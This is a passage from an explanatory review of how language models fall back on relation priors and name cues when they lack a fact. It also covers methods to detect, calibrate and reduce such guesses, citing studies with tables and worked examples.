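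A small classifier using the causal-tracing results identified the scenario 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 74% for the larger Llama 2 model and 78% for the smaller one, compared with 25% by chance. Generic text was the easiest to recognise. Among the other three scenarios, the classifier was right about 67% of the time for GPT-2 XL and mislabelled 52 of 250 recall examples as heuristics.

Even this result may overstate how well the classifier would work elsewhere. The recall examples use fairly well-known subjects, the guesswork examples use obscure ones, and the heuristics examples use invented ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise familiar names. A harder test would use famous subjects for which the model doesn't know a particular fact.

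The token and layer that researchers examine also matter. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, transplanted the last token's vector from one prompt to another in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moving it from a question about the language of France to one about the capital of France made the models answer "French" from the early or middle layers onwards. Moving it from a question about the capital of Japan to one about the capital of France produced "Tokyo" only from 10 to 16 layers later. Yet transplanting the vector for the country's own name worked 90% to 100% of the time in the early layers, so the information about the subject was already present at that token but had not yet reached the last one.

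A researcher who measures at the last token in the middle layers could therefore mistake recall for fallback. Agarwal used familiar items such as countries and common verbs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in the late layers when the subject is obscure.

### Hard cases

The evidence for recall is weakest when the true answer is also the most common one. PRISM leaves many of these facts out of its recall set because it counts any answer the model favours without the subject as prompt bias, even if the model has also stored the fact. Blocking the subject is also less informative for these facts. If blocking returns the probabilities to the relation prior, the correct answer's probability falls by at most 60% for a perfectly known politician, compared with 85% for a chemist.

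Names cause a different problem, because the log-ratio score also rises when the model guesses from the name. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.95 as Astrid Lindgren's country of birth and 0.05 when "She" replaces her name. The score is 2.94, which looks like strong evidence of recall. If invented Swedish names give an average of 0.80, the score against that baseline is only 0.17, so the name explains nearly all of the first score. Saynova and colleagues' name filter works only for people, but the names of towns and bands can also hint at the answer.

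Removing the subject can also change the type of answer a prompt elicits. Without a subject, GPT-2 XL mostly completed prompts about where an organisation was founded with years, because a date can also follow "It was founded in". The filter for prompt bias therefore missed the model's answer that the invented "Oasis of Prejudice" was founded in London. One remedy is to compare only answers of the right type. If years get 80% of the probability without the subject and London gets 2%, London has 10% of what remains. If the model also gives London 10% with the subject, the name has not made London more likely, although the uncorrected score would be 1.61.

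Finally, a model may know something about a subject without knowing enough to answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models that got almost no answers right on some relations, such as who wrote a book, still preferred the right answer to a random one at least 50% of the time. Chance is 50%, so only figures clearly above that are evidence of partial knowledge. Even then, the models may have preferred the right answers because they were more common names.

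Scoring every candidate can reveal partial knowledge that the model's answer does not show. In the earlier example, the subject added 0.5 to the logit of "chemist", but the model still answered "politician". The score is −0.09 for "politician" and 0.41 for "chemist". Although the answer came from the relation prior, the subject had shifted probability towards the correct answer, "chemist".

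## Can these guesses be detected or reduced?

A simple way to check an answer is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. This exposes a guess only if the guess varies, as it nearly always does in the example of the four professions.

For some relations, one answer is much more dominant. Xu and colleagues found that BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% when asked for a religion without a subject. A model that sampled from such a distribution would answer "Christian" five times in a row 59% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely answers even likelier, so this figure rises to at least 80% at a temperature of 0.7 and to 100% under greedy decoding.

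The PopQA answers that models repeat with confidence could also be guesses based on the relation. Every repetition of a question contains the same relation, so it produces the same guess. Asking the question about an invented subject instead can reveal this.

### Signals inside the network

When the subject contributes little to an answer, this might be visible inside the network even if the answer never changes. Cheang and colleagues looked for such signals in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They again separated unassociated errors, which depend less on the subject's name than the average correct answer does, from associated errors, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

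They tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal (Llama-3-8B) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
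| Vector of the question's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All six signals detect unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. When the model knows little about a subject, the subject's vector is about 5% shorter than usual in the middle layers. Less information about the subject then reaches the last token, so the last token's vector depends mostly on the wording of the question. At layer 25, the last-token vectors of unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors.

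Part of the contrast follows from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as unassociated because the subject had little effect on it, so it should be easy to detect with a signal that measures that effect. Page views alone do nearly as well as the network's vectors, so the classifiers may mainly detect obscure subjects.

The choice of relations is a larger problem for relation-prior fallback. Cheang and colleagues used only fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, partly because their answers are hard to guess. None of these relations has a dominant answer, so a model without the fact spreads its probability over many names or dates, and both low probability and disagreement reveal the guess. Those two signals would probably fail for a relation with a dominant answer, such as "Christian". The network's vectors might still reveal the guess, since they can show that the subject contributed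 little even when the model is confident, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### When a surname predicts the answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how detectors perform when a guess is statistically well founded. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, they drew it uniformly from all possible values. They trained small models on 10,000 of these people, using 50 differently worded texts for each, and kept others for testing.

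Several detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, including measures of the model's uncertainty, a score based on attention, and linear classifiers applied to the network's vectors. All of them got worse as $\rho$ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented people.

A model's confidence doesn't indicate whether it recalled a fact about a person or guessed, because confidence reflects only how likely the answer is to be right. At $\rho = 0.9$, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time, even for a person the model has never seen, so a well-calibrated model should be about 90% confident in it.

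Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for kernel regression, a method that predicts a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples. Their examples lie on a sphere. In some regions 99% of the labels agree, and in others the labels are random. Under certain conditions, even a predictor that has memorised every training example gives confident predictions for new examples in the regions of agreement, so a cut-off on confidence can't flag these predictions as unsupported.

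These correlations come from the name, so the controlled experiment tests name-cue guesses, not relation-prior fallback. But the proof doesn't depend on what produces the agreement. If 90% of a relation's true answers are the same, the relation should mislead a confidence-based detector much as a surname does.

Wang and colleagues also tested four real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and consistent when the names appeared together more often. For the two open models on which the researchers could run every detector, detection was barely above chance in the group with the most overlap. This cue is an association between particular names, like Obama and Chicago, so it isn't a relation prior either.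 Answers that share many articles with the question are presumably also correct more often, which would justify some of the extra confidence.

### Removing the favourite answer

If the relation pushes a model towards certain answers, researchers can estimate that push and remove it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a method called contextual calibration. To correct the answer to "Dante was born in", they also ran the prompt "N/A was born in", which gives the prompt-only distribution $p_0(a)$. They averaged it over three meaningless subjects and divided:

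$$\text{corrected score}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{p_0(a)}$$

The model then gives the answer with the highest corrected score, which is the one whose probability the subject raised by the largest factor. The logarithm of this factor is the same score that can separate recall from guessing.

Subtracting $p_0(a)$ worked better than dividing by it when the model could answer with any word in its vocabulary. One likely reason is that division can promote absurd words. If a subject raises an irrelevant word's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, the ratio is 10, whereas the ratio is only 5.2 when the probability of a chemist's profession rises from 0.15 to 0.78.

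On LAMA, the correction helped GPT-3 a great deal when the prompt contained no worked examples, and hardly at all when it contained several.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% → 22.7% | 23.5% → 30.1% |
| 1 | 29.7% → 31.6% | 48.9% → 49.0% |
| 4 | 35.8% → 37.4% | 62.0% → 61.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% → 42.5% | 63.8% → 63.6% |

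Zhao and colleagues attribute many of the errors to a preference for common words, such as "America" when the right answer is a rarer word. But "was born in" can also be followed by "a" or "the", and the correction lowers the scores of these words too. The correction helps less as worked examples are added to the prompt. Since these examples show the model which type of answer to give, this suggests that much of the initial improvement came from getting the type right.

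Xu and colleagues made their correction inside the network, on the vector from which BERT predicts the missing word. They subtracted the corresponding vector for the prompt without a subject, then used the network's final map to turn the result into scores. Because that map is linear, subtracting the vectors subtracts the logits, apart from a constant for each word. Subtracting logits has the same effect on the ranking as dividing probabilities, so the two methods are more similar than they appear.

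The correction changed BERT's answer for the religion of Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim", for the position of the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak from "midfielder" to "goaltender", and for the developer of Digital Negative, an image format, from "Intel" to "Adobe". In each case, the network already contained information about the subject, but the prompt's bias towards another answer had outweighed it.

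### When the correction helps and when it hurts

The four invented professions show both effects. Suppose the model knows a little about a chemist, whose name adds 0.5 to the logit of "chemist". It also knows a little about a politician who has published a memoir, and her name adds 0.3 to the logit of "politician" and 0.5 to that of "writer".

| Answer | No subject | The chemist | Ratio | The politician | Ratio |
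|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| Footballer | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Writer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Chemist | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Without the correction, the model answers "politician" for both people. Dividing by the prompt-only distribution changes the chemist's answer to "chemist", because that is the only answer the name made more likely. But it also changes the politician's correct answer to "writer". Subtracting the prompt-only probabilities instead gives the same two results.

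The correction makes the second answer worse because it discards useful information. If 40% of the people in question are politicians, that fact should count when the evidence about one person is weak. Removing the model's preference for common answers makes sense only if all answers are equally common, or if the preference doesn't match the true frequencies.

This explains much of what Xu and colleagues found. These are their results for hand-written prompts.

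| Model | WIKI-UNI (balanced) | LAMA (unbalanced) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.0% → 24.2% | 37.1% → 32.4% |
| BERT-large | 22.6% → 26.1% | 38.7% → 32.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 20.1% → 24.0% | 36.4% → 30.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% → 31.9% | 51.9% → 48.4% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as the removal of undeserved credit. Some of them probably are, but the politician in the example would also count as a loss, even though the model had some information about her. To support their interpretation, they removed the LAMA questions whose answers were among a prompt's 32 favourites, after which the correction raised BERT-base's accuracy by up to 10.8 points. This is weak support, because the removed questions are the ones on which the correction is most likely to lower accuracy.

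A partial correction might work better. Dividing by $p_0(a)^\alpha$ leaves the answers unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and applies the full correction at $\alpha = 1$. In the example, any $\alpha$ between 0.49 and 0.71 gives the correct answer for both people. But that range depends on the invented numbers, and a developer would need questions with known answers to choose $\alpha$.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) applies a similar adjustable setting to a preference for frequent words that isn't tied to any relation. On grade-school mathematics problems, the best setting reduced errors in all nine models tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Choosing each model's best setting after seeing the results also makes some improvement almost certain.

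The correction also depends on a good estimate of the prompt-only distribution. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example in which "N/A" isn't neutral. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question and "N/A" replaces both, the model may answer yes because the two match. In models that answer questions about images, *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) found that a correction of this kind was reliable only when the estimated prior favoured the ordinary answer, which depended on how the question was asked.

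No version of this correction can supply a missing fact. If the name contributes nothing, the probabilities with and without it are the same and every ratio is 1. Tiny accidental differences then decide the answer, which amounts to picking one of the four professions arbitrarily and is right 25% of the time. Always answering "politician" is right 40% of the time, so the correction makes guesses less accurate for subjects the model knows nothing about.

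### Is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish such facts from ones the model had not stored, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if, without the passage, the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two asking for the attribute and two for the subject.

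By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Google's smaller Gemma 3 models were missing many more facts. The share neither encoded nor known was 85% for the version with 1 billion parameters and 23% for the one with 27 billion.

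The results for obscure pages matter most for fallback. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited ones. So a strong model that gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject may well have stored the right one.

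The definitions probably exaggerate this gap. A fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if it passes all four, including the two questions that run backwards from attribute to subject. The passages also average 116 words, which may help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Every subject is at least mentioned in Wikipedia, so the most obscure people are missing from the test.

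A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of fictional countries. They trained one copy on each fact in five forms, such as a statement, a question and an instruction, and the other only on statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

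| Request for one of the new capitals | Trained on statements only | Trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Neither copy had seen the last three forms in training. Both learned the new capitals from the same text and completed the statements almost perfectly, so the differences must come from what they had learned earlier about answering requests. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new capitals did not help with the third form.

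Jang and colleagues also restored the answers without further training. They replaced the vector just before the answer in "- Capital of X:" with the one from "The capital of X is", and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. A vector from a question about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the replacement can't simply have supplied the answer. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%.

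A model that gives a typical answer to one wording may therefore have learned the fact and produce it for another wording. But the models tested were small and learned invented facts from uniform sentences, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the failed requests produced common capitals or something else. The problem was also milder in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the statement-only copy correctly answered 60.3% of the requests in the "- Capital of X:" form.

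### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this seems to help them recall stored facts. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly produced better guesses, the difference should have been smaller.

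Why reasoning helps is less obvious for questions that need no intermediate steps, such as where a person was born. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for all three models tested on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

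This measure would be useless for relations with few answers. A model that always falls back on the prior over the four professions has an 80% chance of naming "chemist" at least once in ten samples, whoever the subject is. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem in one set of questions by choosing relations with many possible answers. Their other set was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions.

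They found two explanations. One is that a longer text gives the network more computation before it answers. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the accuracy of single answers still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself matters. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, however, more filler made results on SimpleQA-Verified worse.

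The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gemini named the wrong man when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the recalled facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than adding meaningless text of similar length.

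Models can also make up the related facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference is because some questions are harder, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, checking those facts required a web search, and a developer with access to web search could look up the answer instead.

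Neither study counted how often reasoning replaced a relation's most common answer with the right one. If the model never stored the fact, reasoning could even make the most common answer look better supported.

### Refusing or looking it up

A model can decline to answer when it lacks the fact. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

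The trade-off depends on how popular the subjects are. Among answers about the least popular subjects, 94% are unassociated errors. If these rates held at every level of popularity, refusal training would stop about 77 wrong answers per 100 questions about those subjects and lose one or two right ones. For the most popular subjects, it would stop about 32 wrong answers and lose 15 right ones.

Models also refuse less reliably when their guesses are well founded. In the surname experiment by Wang and colleagues, models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often as $\rho$ rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. The usual tests also encourage guessing, because they score it higher than admitting ignorance.

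Of these remedies, only looking up the answer can supply a fact the model never learned. But early experiments by Cao and colleagues showed that a retrieved paragraph helps only when it contains the answer. The right document may also be hardest to find for obscure subjects, which the model is least likely to know about.
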